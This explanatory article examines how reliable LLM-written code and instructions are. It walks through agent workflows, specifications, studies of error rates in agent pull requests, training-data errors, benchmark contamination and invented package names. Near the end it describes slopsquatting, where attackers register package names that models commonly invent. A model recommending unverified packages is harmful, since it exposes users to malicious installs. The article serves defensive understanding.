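# Reliability and human oversight of code and instructions generated by language models

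## What it means to trust generated code and instructions

A large language model is a program that continues text. On request, it can write an essay or a joke, but it can also write something for a person to use, such as a program, a change to an existing program, a recipe or a repair procedure. Such a usable product is called an artefact. People run the code, often inside systems that serve thousands of others, and carry out the instructions themselves. Trusting an artefact means acting on it without redoing the work that produced it.

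Models already write a large share of new code, at least by the companies' own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, counts proposed changes instead. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, cites the site's figure that more than 40% of proposed changes in September 2026 began as an AI agent's first draft, up from 17% in March.

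These percentages measure different things, and no such percentage is evidence that the code is correct. Google counts new code, Anthropic counts merged code, and GitHub counts the first drafts it can detect, even if a person later rewrote them. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, compares claims from eleven companies and gives the same warning about what they measure. Counts from outside the companies are lower. Fortune (2026) cites a January study in *Science* that put the AI-written share of Python functions on GitHub at about 29% in the United States. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used open-source packages and found disclosed AI involvement in 5.32% of July's commits (saved changes). That figure is a minimum because it excludes undisclosed use. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai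 says AI now influences almost all code at Google* quotes Pichai calling his own earlier figure "meaningless" because AI now influences all the code that Google touches.

Instructions are harder to count. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a dripping tap leaves no trace in a repository.

### How a model produces an artefact

A language model works in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This loop produces both hundred-line programs and ten-step cleaning procedures without running the programs or trying the procedures.

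The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text and code. In later rounds, they reward answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Automatic checks are fairly easy to build for code, because a computer can run a generated program and score the result. A computer can't run a procedure for cleaning a tap, so the reward for a good one depends on someone's opinion of the text.

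Suppose a model is writing an online shop's rule for free delivery and has written `if total`. Both `>` and `>=` often follow that phrase in programs. A clear request makes the right symbol more likely, and the model usually produces it, but a program with the wrong symbol looks just as finished.

A coding agent adds contact with a real computer. The model still produces only text, but the software around it treats some of that text as commands:

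1. A person describes the task.
2. The model writes a command, for instance to open a file.
3. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the output to the model's text.
4. The model continues from this longer text. It may edit the file, run the tests, get an error message back and edit again.
5. The loop ends when the model writes that the task is done, or when it reaches a limit on time or cost.

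Older tools completed lines while a programmer typed. *Agentic Much?* (2026) distinguishes agents such as Cursor, Claude Code and Codex by their autonomy, since they can produce a whole proposed change from a written description. The study examined 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of them had adopted agents by 21 February 2026. One developer can also run several agents at once, one on a bug and another on a new feature, as Kumari points out in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*.

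A case from Anthropic shows what the loop adds. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it isolated the debugging flag that triggered the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would otherwise have taken two to three days. Claude could not have found the flag by generating text alone, because the answer depended on how the machines behaved.

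Retrying removes many of the errors that show up as a crash or a failed test. But the agent can't react to an error that produces no message, and in step 5 the model itself declares the work finished.

### Correctness depends on a specification

A program is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification, which states what the program must do. The specification may be a sentence in an email or, if someone wants a mathematical proof, a formula that a machine can check. It defines which inputs the program must handle and which outputs are acceptable for each. A program P is correct if, for every input x that the specification allows, P finishes and its output P(x) is acceptable for x.

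The online shop's request is "Free delivery on orders of €50 or more, otherwise €4.95." If x is the value of the order, the fee must be 0 when x ≥ 50 and 4.95 when x < 50. A program that uses `>` instead of `>=` gives the right fee for every value except exactly €50.00, but it is still incorrect because the definition covers every input.

Whether an artefact is "correct" depends on whether it does what the written request says and whether the request asks for the right thing. A computer can do much of the work of checking the code against the request, but it cannot check the request against what the shop's owner wants. Running the program more often does not help with this second check, because the code and its tests may both follow the same mistaken sentence in the request.

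The wording matters more as agents improve. Anthropic reports that its staff now need to give Claude only the goal, not the method, but that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. The company also gives Claude problems with no clear specification, where the engineer is unsure what the answer looks like. A person still has to decide what counts as "correct" for these tasks.

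Instructions have specifications too, although hardly anyone writes them out in full. Someone who asks how to clean a tap also wants the sink to stay undamaged, but doesn't expect to have to say so.

### One code change, from request to revert

The shop keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that holds every past version. An employee gives the delivery request to a coding agent. The agent finds the file that computes the fee, adds the new rule and writes three tests: an order of €49.99 should pay €4.95, and orders of €50.00 and €80.00 should pay nothing. These join the shop's test suite, a finite set of inputs with expected results. (Between €0.00 and €1,000.00 there are 100,001 possible order values, and the agent has picked three of them. The one at €50.00 would catch a stray `>`; the other two would not.)

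The agent runs the whole suite and an old test fails, because it checks that an €80 order is charged for delivery. The agent reads the error message and updates the test, which is right here because the rule has changed. In another case, the same edit could hide a fault.

Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change to the repository. Colleagues see the removed and added lines side by side and a short description. The pull request also triggers automatic checks, called continuous integration. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* lists typical ones: a search for leftover to-do notes, a check of the code's layout, and tests of whether the change breaks existing functions or connected services. Many projects also scan for security flaws at this point.

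A colleague then reviews the change and can approve it, ask for corrections or reject it. This change is short, and the colleague approves it. Agents' proposals tend to give reviewers more to check. According to GitHub figures reported by Rojas, about 87% of the pull requests that agents start change more than one file, compared with 79% of those without detected agent involvement.

After approval, someone merges the change into the main version of the code, and the next release puts it on the live site. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of the same GitHub data, 90% of pull requests with detected agent involvement were merged within two weeks in September 2026, against about 86% of the rest. In February, the rate for pull requests with agent involvement was 83%, lower than for the rest. A merge shows that someone accepted the change, which is weaker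 than evidence that the change works.

Three weeks after the release, the shop's bookkeeper notices that delivery is costing more than it should. A customer with €60 of goods and a €15 voucher pays €45 and still gets free delivery. The owner had meant the €50 minimum to apply *after* vouchers, but the request didn't specify this, and the agent used the value before vouchers. The tests passed, and the reviewer had no reason to object. An error that passes every check and reaches use, as this one did, is called an escaped error.

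The team reverts the change by merging another that undoes it. Once the revert is live, the shop charges €4.95 on every order again. The revert takes minutes, but it does not recover the fees the shop failed to charge. Someone then rewrites the request to say "after vouchers" and adds a test with a €60 basket and a €15 voucher.

Reverts, which Google calls rollbacks, leave a record, so people use them as a rough sign of bad changes. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* quotes Pichai as saying that rollbacks fell by a third in the four weeks after the company launched its Argon model, while engineers submitted 30% more changes. Mint adds that the timing does not establish how much of the improvement comes from AI. Rollbacks also reflect only faults that somebody noticed and thought worth undoing, so by this measure the shop's delivery rule would have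 looked like a success for three weeks.

### One household job, from question to finished tap

A person asks a chatbot how to remove limescale, the chalky deposit that hard water leaves, from the base of a kitchen tap. The reply is to wrap a cloth soaked in white vinegar round the base for an hour, scrub with an old toothbrush, then rinse and dry. Vinegar does dissolve limescale. The person follows the steps, and that evening the tap is clean.

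The next morning there is a dull ring in the marble worktop. Marble, like limescale, is mostly calcium carbonate, and the acid has dissolved a little of both. Rinsing will not restore the polish. Many replies would have warned about natural stone, but this one did not, and the owner had not thought to mention the marble.

As at the shop, the procedure did what was requested, but the request left something out. This time, no colleague read the procedure before it was used, and there was no test suite to run it against. One person wrote the request, followed the steps and inspected the result. Unless the owner complains to somebody, the next person with a marble worktop may well get the same reply.

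### Where code and instructions differ

The shop could test its new rule with made-up orders on a copy of the site before any customer used it, but the tap's owner had only one tap. Most instructions are first tried on the real object, by the person who needs the result. This difference between code and instructions has exceptions. A program that rewrites a live database or moves a machine also has its first full run on the real thing, and a careful person can try vinegar on a hidden corner first.

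A run of code is also easy to repeat. The same program with the same input normally gives the same output (network delays and deliberate randomness are the usual exceptions), so a tester who finds a fault can show it to a colleague and later confirm that the fix worked. Instructions are harder to repeat exactly because people follow them differently and in different conditions. Told to "leave it for an hour", one person might wait forty minutes and another might leave it overnight. Even if a method works well on a steel sink, that is poor evidence that it will work on marble.

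Code and physical instructions can differ most in how easily they are undone. A repository keeps the old version of the code, and restoring it is routine, but this doesn't recall an email or a parcel that the code has already sent. Physical instructions are meant to change the world, and some of those changes, such as cutting a plank, can't be reversed. Others, such as changing a setting on a phone, are easy to undo.

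Automatic tests, reviewers, monitoring software and users can all catch faulty code in a shared system, and one complaint can lead to a repair for everybody. Generated instructions have only one reader, who asked because they did not know how to do the job and so may not recognise a bad step. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, makes them even less likely to notice it.

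Code and instructions with the same error rate can carry different risks. A mistake in instructions is more likely to go straight into use and stay there. Mistakes in code are easier to find and remove, but an undetected one can reach every user of the system at once.

### The order of work

Someone deciding whether to rely on a piece of generated code or a set of instructions can start by estimating how often errors get past checking. Let e be the share of similar outputs that are wrong and c the share of those wrong outputs that a check catches. The share of all outputs that are wrong and still reach use is e × (1 − c). Hypothetically, if 10 in 100 outputs are wrong and the check catches 80% of those, 2 in 100 get through. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how much harm each error does.

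That gives an order for the work:

1. Estimate the error rate for this kind of task. Without it, nobody can tell how much checking is worth paying for.
2. Look for known causes. Errors with a common source, such as a bad habit in the training data, recur in recognisable places.
3. Check, with methods chosen for the errors they can catch. A test suite will find a wrong symbol and miss a wrong request.
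4. Decide who may approve the artefact, and do it before the artefact arrives. That person needs the knowledge to judge it and the standing to refuse it.
5. Limit the damage from whatever gets through. Had the shop offered the new delivery rule to one customer in twenty at first, it would have lost roughly a twentieth of the fees. A drop of vinegar behind the tap would have left a mark the size of a drop.

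## Estimating how often generated code is wrong

Before anyone has checked a piece of code, the only evidence about e, the share of similar outputs that are wrong, comes from earlier work of the same kind. Most people rely on published figures, which for generated code range from about 4% of changes to about half. Researchers disagree on whether agents do better or worse than people.

Some of the spread comes from whether researchers count errors before or after review. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes, 16 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 12 of the wrong changes and none of the correct ones. The project merges 88 changes, 4 of which are wrong, so a researcher who looks only at merged code will report an error rate of about 4.5% rather than 16%. Someone deciding how carefully to review the agent's changes needs the 16% figure, while someone deciding whether to use the project's released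 code needs the 4.5% figure.

### Reverts and security smells

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, September 2026) measures what happened to code after it was merged. The study covers 37,623 pull requests in 2,807 public GitHub repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Five commercial agents (Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027. The pull requests come from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work, and Kraishan added the 90 days of history that followed each merge.

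To find reverts, Kraishan took the file that each pull request had changed most and searched the messages of later commits to that file for revert-style wording. Such commits followed 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. The rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) were not distinguishable from the human rate. The pooled rate for all five agents is about 7.7%, which is below the human rate mostly because Codex supplied about three quarters of the merged agent changes.

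Kraishan also searched the added code for security smells, which are patterns, such as a password typed directly into a program, that often accompany a vulnerability but don't prove that anyone could exploit it. Among the 8,933 pull requests with Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code, the search found at least one smell in 2.9% of those by agents and 4.6% of those by people. Claude Code's rate was much higher, at 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, against 52 for people, and a longer change gives the search more text to match. Per added line, every agent's rate was close to the human rate.

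This kind of search is crude. One of Kraishan's early patterns also matched ordinary import lines and inflated its category about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it. Code with a low smell rate can also still have many real flaws. Kraishan cites a laboratory study in which roughly 40% of Copilot's answers to security-relevant prompts were vulnerable.

The agents are more than a year old, and the repositories are all public, with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Nobody assigned tasks at random, so if developers gave Codex the easy ones, it would look good even if it were no better than the other agents.

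Two details of the method further weaken the revert figures. As Kraishan describes it, the search flags any revert-style commit to the file, even one that undoes someone else's change, so a frequently edited file will collect more flags regardless of who wrote the pull request. Also, the human pull requests come from 810 repositories that contain only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests, while the revert comparison uses 17,756 from Codex alone. At least 8,000 of the Codex pull requests must therefore come from projects with no human pull requests in the sample. If those projects are less active, that explains some of Codex's advantage.

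### Fixes in the same dataset

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, started from the same AIDev data and reached the opposite conclusion. They looked for follow-up fixes instead of reverts, in repositories with at least 500 stars. A later pull request became a candidate if it merged within 30 days, carried a "fix" label and edited at least one of the same substantive files. Two of the researchers then labelled a sample of pairs by hand, judging whether the later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced, and the team used a language model to label the rest.

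Candidates followed 22.9% of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, but verified fixes followed only 4.5%. So about four in five of the apparent repairs had nothing to do with a fault in the original change, at least by this test. That is a good reason to distrust any count that relies on shared files and commit messages, and Kraishan's revert count is one. (The model's judgements weren't perfect. When one of the researchers re-checked a sample, 54 of the 60 pairs that the model had called fixes held up.)

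Over the same period, verified fixes followed 3.68% of agents' merges and 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.10 to 2.39. Codex had the highest fix rate of the five agents, at 5.5%, although it had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's data. Both can be true because a team that can repair a faulty change with a small correction has little reason to revert it.

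Takerngsaksiri and colleagues treat their rates as minimums, because they miss repairs that take longer than 30 days or happen in a different file.

A third group, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), also used AIDev and found almost no difference between agents and people. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, they matched 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones from the same Python repositories and periods. They traced each bug-fixing commit back to the commit that had introduced the bug. Agents' pull requests contained a bug-introducing commit slightly less often than people's, but the gap was negligible and statistically significant in only one of four periods. They identified bug fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" and "resolve", which programmers also use for other things.

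### More recent code

Those three studies use code from 2025. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) uses data up to May 2026. Xia and Miller chose 182 repositories where agents contribute regularly and followed every added line from its merge until a later commit changed or deleted it.

Agents' and people's lines were changed at similar rates overall, but for different reasons. Corrective commits, mostly bug fixes, changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate than people's, and within 180 days bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The confidence interval for the 49% runs from 5% to 112%, so the direction of the difference is much better established than its size. For reverts, the interval includes both much lower and much higher rates for agents, so the data don't show whether Kraishan's revert figures still hold.

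Some of the "human" lines probably came from AI too, since developers can paste in generated code without leaving a trace, so the results would tend to understate the difference. The results also varied widely between projects, and agents' code needed relatively more rework in projects that merged more pull requests without review. The data combine a year's worth of models, so they don't provide a rate for any one of them, or for any model released since May.

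### Figures from companies that sell checking tools

The best-known claim that generated code is worse than human-written code comes from CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025). CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests, 320 with signs of AI co-authorship and 150 without. On average, it found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI pull requests as in the human ones (10.83 against 6.45).

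An "issue" here is a problem with a proposed change, and it can be minor. Readability issues showed the biggest gap and were more than three times as common in AI pull requests. Logic and correctness problems, which matter more to someone relying on the code, were 75% more common. But CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request, not per line, so if the AI changes were longer, that would explain some of the gap. It also assumed that pull requests without signs of AI use were written by humans, which it admits it can't guarantee.

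*The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) is an online survey of 200 American technology managers. Hanover Research conducted it for New Relic, which sells software for monitoring systems in use. Of the managers, 78% said that production incidents had increased over the past 12 months, and 82% said that AI-generated code had caused at least one production problem in the past six months. Yet 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human code at the time of review.

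Nobody counted failures per change, so these answers don't give an error rate. The organisations were also releasing software more often. A company that doubles its changes while cutting the failure rate per change by a quarter will still have 50% more incidents. New Relic's web summary of the survey goes further than the survey and describes the extra incidents as "directly tied to AI code".

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a similar survey by Undo, a debugging company, in which 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders reported an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. Large companies ship many changes, so this figure could be high even if few changes fail. If each company had made 1,000 AI-assisted changes in that time, a failure rate of one in 600 would give about 81% of them at least one incident.

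The evidence is also less independent than it seems, because three organisations report a finding that only CodeRabbit measured. New Relic states that AI-generated code introduces "roughly 1.7 times more critical runtime issues", and links the claim to CodeRabbit's *State of the AI vs. Human Code Generation Report*. But CodeRabbit's figure is a ratio of issues found in pull requests, not of failures in running software. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* then credits the finding to New Relic's study and rounds it up to "close to twice as many".

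### Code that passes its tests

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed fixes). Maintainers decide which changes are merged into a project. The patches were for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues on which a model succeeds if its patch passes automatic tests. Most of the patches had passed these tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written them.

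Reviewers can be inconsistent or picky, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR used that rate as the baseline. A model would therefore score 50% if they accepted 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

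Using 50% directly as e would be a mistake, because some of the rejected patches worked but were badly written, while others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR stresses that human developers don't work this way. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Benchmark tests can also be too strict, and OpenAI has pointed out that tests taken from pull requests sometimes reject valid solutions. Still, passing the tests can be a very different standard from being acceptable to a maintainer, and this does carry over to other projects.

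### Why the figures differ

| Source | What it counts | Agents | People | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Revert-style commit to the most-changed file | 6.1% to 14.5% of merged changes | 11.5% | 90 days |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified follow-up fix | 3.68% of merged changes | 2.34% | 30 days |
| Xia and Miller | Line changed by a bug fix | 4.0% of lines | 2.7% | 180 days |
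| CodeRabbit | Issue found in a pull request | 10.83 per pull request | 6.45 | None |
| METR | Test-passing patch that a maintainer would not merge | About half, after adjustment | Used as the baseline | None |
| New Relic | Manager reports a production problem from AI code | 82% of organisations | No comparison | 6 months |

Whether the online shop's faulty delivery rule is counted depends on the middle of this table. A count of review findings would miss it because the reviewer didn't object to it. A 90-day count of reverts would include it because the team undid it after three weeks. A count of follow-up fixes would include it only if someone had labelled the later pull request a fix. A survey would include it only if the manager considered undercharging for delivery a "production incident".

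A longer change is more likely to contain a fault because it has more lines that could be wrong. If every line had a 0.1% chance of containing a fault, independently of the others, a 50-line change would have about a 5% chance of being faulty and a 500-line change about 39%. A programmer or agent who wrote 500-line changes would be as careful per line as one who wrote 50-line changes, but would look about eight times worse if faults were counted per pull request.

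The choice of tasks can have as large an effect. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' full Python sample, projects merged 90% of Codex's pull requests and 38% of Devin's. Projects merged well-structured jobs, such as changes to build scripts, more readily than new functions, though the gap narrowed late in the period. The difference between two agents may therefore partly come from the jobs people gave them, and none of these field studies can fully separate this effect from the agents' own performance.

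Error estimates also depend on how long researchers track the code. Half of the follow-up fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days arrived in the first week, which suggests that most of the obvious faults surface within a month. A mistake in the code that closes the accounts at the end of the year won't surface until then, because nobody runs that code earlier.

About 5% seems a fair first guess for the share of small changes that are wrong after passing review, though 10% is quite possible. For an agent's first attempt, before review, the range is more like 10% to 50%. These are judgements from uneven evidence, and the second range is too wide to plan with. Still, error rates in that range would make skipping review reckless, and the shop should start collecting its own figures.

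### Measuring one's own rate

The shop first has to decide what counts as a failure. "The code did something the owner didn't want" is a better definition than "somebody reverted it" because it includes faults that the team quietly patched. The shop then takes all the agent's changes of one kind that went live at least 90 days ago. Someone compares each change with the original request and with what happened in the accounts, because waiting for complaints would miss too many failures.

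Suppose the shop finds 6 failures among 120 merged changes. That is 5%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Suppose its records also show that reviewers stopped 14 faulty changes before merging and rejected nothing else. The agent then made 134 proposals, of which 20 were wrong, so e is about 15%. Review caught 14 of the 20, so c is 70%. The shop now has both numbers in e × (1 − c) and can see whether its problem lies more with the agent or the review.

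For an easier kind of job, such as rewording product pages, the shop may find no failures at all. This doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves p ≈ 3/n.

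If no trial fails, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 10% after 30 trials, about 1% after 300, and about 0.1% after 3,000. For example, if the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on the job. At 40 changes a month, it would mean one bad change every two and a half months, which is tolerable for a product description and probably not for a payment system. Most teams will find it hard to show a much lower error rate by counting alone. At 40 changes a month, the shop needs seven and a half months to collect 300 trials and would need more than six years to collect 3,000.

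The trials also have to resemble the work that comes next. Running the same ten requests 30 times each gives 300 results, but those results are mostly evidence about those ten requests. Leaving out awkward changes because they seemed unusual makes the bound too optimistic.

### What breaks the estimate

A new model version can make the old error count useless, even if the new model is better. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests but had faults in their core function. A shop that relied on its tests could have seen its results improve while more errors got past them. Changing the agent's instructions or tools can also make the old count useless. A shop can update its estimate by rerunning a set of past tasks after each change, but 30 results without an error rule out only error rates above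 about 10%.

A new kind of task is easier to overlook because the software hasn't changed. Three hundred error-free edits to product pages are poor evidence of how well it will write voucher rules, where one misplaced condition costs money on every order. The shop should keep a separate count for each kind of work and return to its cautious initial estimate for any kind it hasn't counted yet.

Undetected failures are worse, because they are recorded as successes. If the shop's check detects a share d of failures, the chance of a clean record over n trials with error rate p becomes (1 − d × p)ⁿ, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). For 300 apparently clean trials, that bound is 2% if the check detects half of the failures and 10% if it detects a tenth.

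The shop can get a rough value for d by planting known faults in copies of old changes and seeing how many the checker finds. Planted faults are usually easier to spot than real ones, so the result will overstate how well the checker finds real faults. A checker who knows only the written request will never find a case like the voucher.

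## Finding the errors that come from training data

Reviewers can work out where to look for errors if they know the cause in the training data, but not from an error rate. Outsiders can rarely inspect the data, so they usually have to infer the cause from what the error looks like. Even a rough guess helps, because a check that catches an outdated command may miss an invented library.

### Common code and common mistakes

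A model tends to repeat any mistake that is common in public code. Rewarding it for code that passes tests counteracts this tendency, but only for mistakes the tests detect.

Outdated calls are the clearest example of errors that come from training data. Pandas, a Python library for working with tables, used to let programmers add rows with the `append` method. Its developers marked the method as outdated in version 1.4, in January 2022, and removed it in version 2.0, in April 2023, but tutorials that use it are still online. If a model's training data contained 900 examples of `append` and 100 of its replacement, `concat`, in similar contexts, a model relying on prediction alone would write `append` about nine times in ten, even though it no longer works in current versions.

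The old call crashes on pandas 2.0, gives a warning on 1.4 and runs normally on older versions. A reviewer can expose the problem by running the code in a fresh installation with the same library versions as the live system. Python hides some warnings by default, but starting it with `-W error` turns them into errors. Stating the pandas version in the request makes the model more likely to use the newer call. A common bug that produces no warning, such as a loop that stops one item early, needs a test with a known answer.

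Asking a model again may not correct an error that comes from its training data, because the wrong answer may also be the most probable one. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that this is true of many invented packages, which are software libraries that a model names although they don't exist. In one experiment, the researchers restricted four models to their more probable tokens. This should have reduced the inventions if they came from unlucky random draws, but the rate rose slightly. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is, did reduce the rate, although for OpenAI's models the difference was small within the normal range.

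### Rare languages and private libraries

Where the training data contain few examples, a model tends to use whatever is common elsewhere. New software is scarce in the data because little code used it before training ended. All 16 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested in Python invented more packages when asked about topics or packages that had become popular in the previous year.

Programming languages with less public code can have the same problem. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares four languages. A small DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) invented 10.2% of the package names in its JavaScript answers, 12.6% in Python, 24.4% in Ruby and 44.8% in Rust. A version with 1.3 billion parameters did worse in every language, and also did worst in Rust. These models are small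 and old, so the order of the languages is more informative than the rates.

*Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) tested nine current models on 202 real software issues in 13 languages that other benchmarks mostly neglect, including Clojure, Erlang, Haskell and Swift. Each model made three attempts at every issue. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 81.5% of its attempts, GPT 6.1 Sol in 78.4%, Kimi K3 in 63.7% and Qwen 3.6 27B in 16.7%. The average across all nine models ranged from 48.1% in Clojure to 73.5% in Erlang, so success rates varied more between models than between languages.

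The benchmark has no Python tasks, so it can't show how much a shortage of training data lowers scores. Scores also don't closely match how rare each language is. Opus 5.5 succeeded in every attempt in Erlang but in only 69.2% of its attempts in Swift, the main language for iPhone apps. With 12 to 27 tasks per language, one unusually hard task can move a score by several points. The researchers also removed most of the tasks that a weaker model had solved in all three attempts, which makes the scores lower than they would be on everyday work.

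Opus 5.5 solved 73.8% of the issues in all three attempts and 89.1% in at least one. So for about 15% of the issues, the same model given the same request sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. One good result in an unfamiliar language is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good.

Faulty tests can also cause a low score. Dobrovolskii and colleagues scored the same Opus 5.5 patches for 63 of the tasks before and after the tests were repaired, and the success rate rose from 29.1% to 67.2%. A team that sees poor results in a rare language should therefore read a few of the failures before attributing them to the model.

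Private libraries are the extreme case, because their code may not appear in the training data. Suppose the shop's own delivery library has a function called `fee_for(basket)`. A chatbot that has never seen the library might write `calculate_shipping(order)`, which resembles other shops' code. A coding agent can open the file and find the right name. If it guesses instead, running the code will usually expose the invented function at once. A wrong assumption about a function that does exist is harder to find. If `fee_for` returns cents and the model assumes euros, the program still runs, but every fee is 100 times too high. The shop should give the agent the library's documentation, including units, and check one fee against a hand calculation.

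### Benchmarks that a model has already seen

Published scores can be too high because the answers were in the training data. This could easily happen with SWE-bench, the source of METR's patches. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026), the full set has 2,294 tasks drawn from issues and pull requests in 12 widely used Python projects. Both the problems and the fixes were on public pages that model developers may collect for training. A model that has seen a fix can reproduce part of it, and the test suite will pass whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it.

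The usual check is to compare the model's results on tasks from before and after the end of its training data. Suppose it solves 40 of 50 older tasks and 30 of 50 newer ones. If the two sets are equally hard, 60% is the better forecast for new work. The 20-point drop has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 38 points, so even 100 tasks give only a rough estimate of how much memory helped. The newer tasks may also be harder. A second model whose training data include both sets can help rule this out, because its score should also drop on the newer tasks if they are harder.

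The comparison needs a cutoff date, which developers often don't disclose. Dobrovolskii and colleagues point out that a model's release date isn't enough to determine its cutoff, and that nobody can rule out an overlap between their public tasks and the training data. Their software can collect new tasks from after any chosen date, which is a better long-term solution than any fixed list of tasks.

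The shop's private repository has an advantage here, since its old problems were probably never in public training data. But an agent that reruns a past task may find the answer in the repository's history. Whoever sets up the trial has to remove all later commits first, or the result could reflect how well the agent searches the history instead of how well it solves the task.

### Packages that don't exist

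Most programs rely on packages that other people wrote. Python programmers usually get theirs from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. A single command, such as `pip install` followed by a name, downloads and installs whatever the registry holds under that name.

Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with at least 21.7% for open models. The average rate was 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

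In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five newer models the same questions in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries.

| Model | Invented share of packages, Python | Invented share of packages, JavaScript | Answers with at least one invention, both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
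| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

The open model in the group, DeepSeek V3.2, is no longer far behind. Otherwise the models have improved little, with overall rates (3.63% to 5.02% of packages) about the same as those of the best commercial models in 2024. All five models now do worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the earlier result. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share of affected answers partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

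These figures come from a preprint by one independent researcher, who has already lowered earlier versions of them by about a fifth. One mistake in those versions was counting correct import statements as invented packages when a package's name in code differs from its name in the registry. The questions have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, in which case the true rates are higher. An agent that looks packages up as it works could do much better, but Churilov didn't test that.

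An invented package name is more than a nuisance because anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm. An attacker can ask popular models for code, collect the names they invent, and publish a harmful package under one of them. The next person who follows a model's suggestion to use that name installs the harmful package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

The attack depends on models inventing the same package name repeatedly, which they often do. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Churilov found 104 names that all five models tested had invented. Models' errors are correlated, perhaps because the models learned from tutorials that use the same informal name, so asking a second model to confirm a package is a poor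 check.

People do install such packages. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, recounts how Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing, and saw 30,000 downloads in three months. (Automated scanners and mirrors also download packages, so this doesn't mean 30,000 deceived programmers.)

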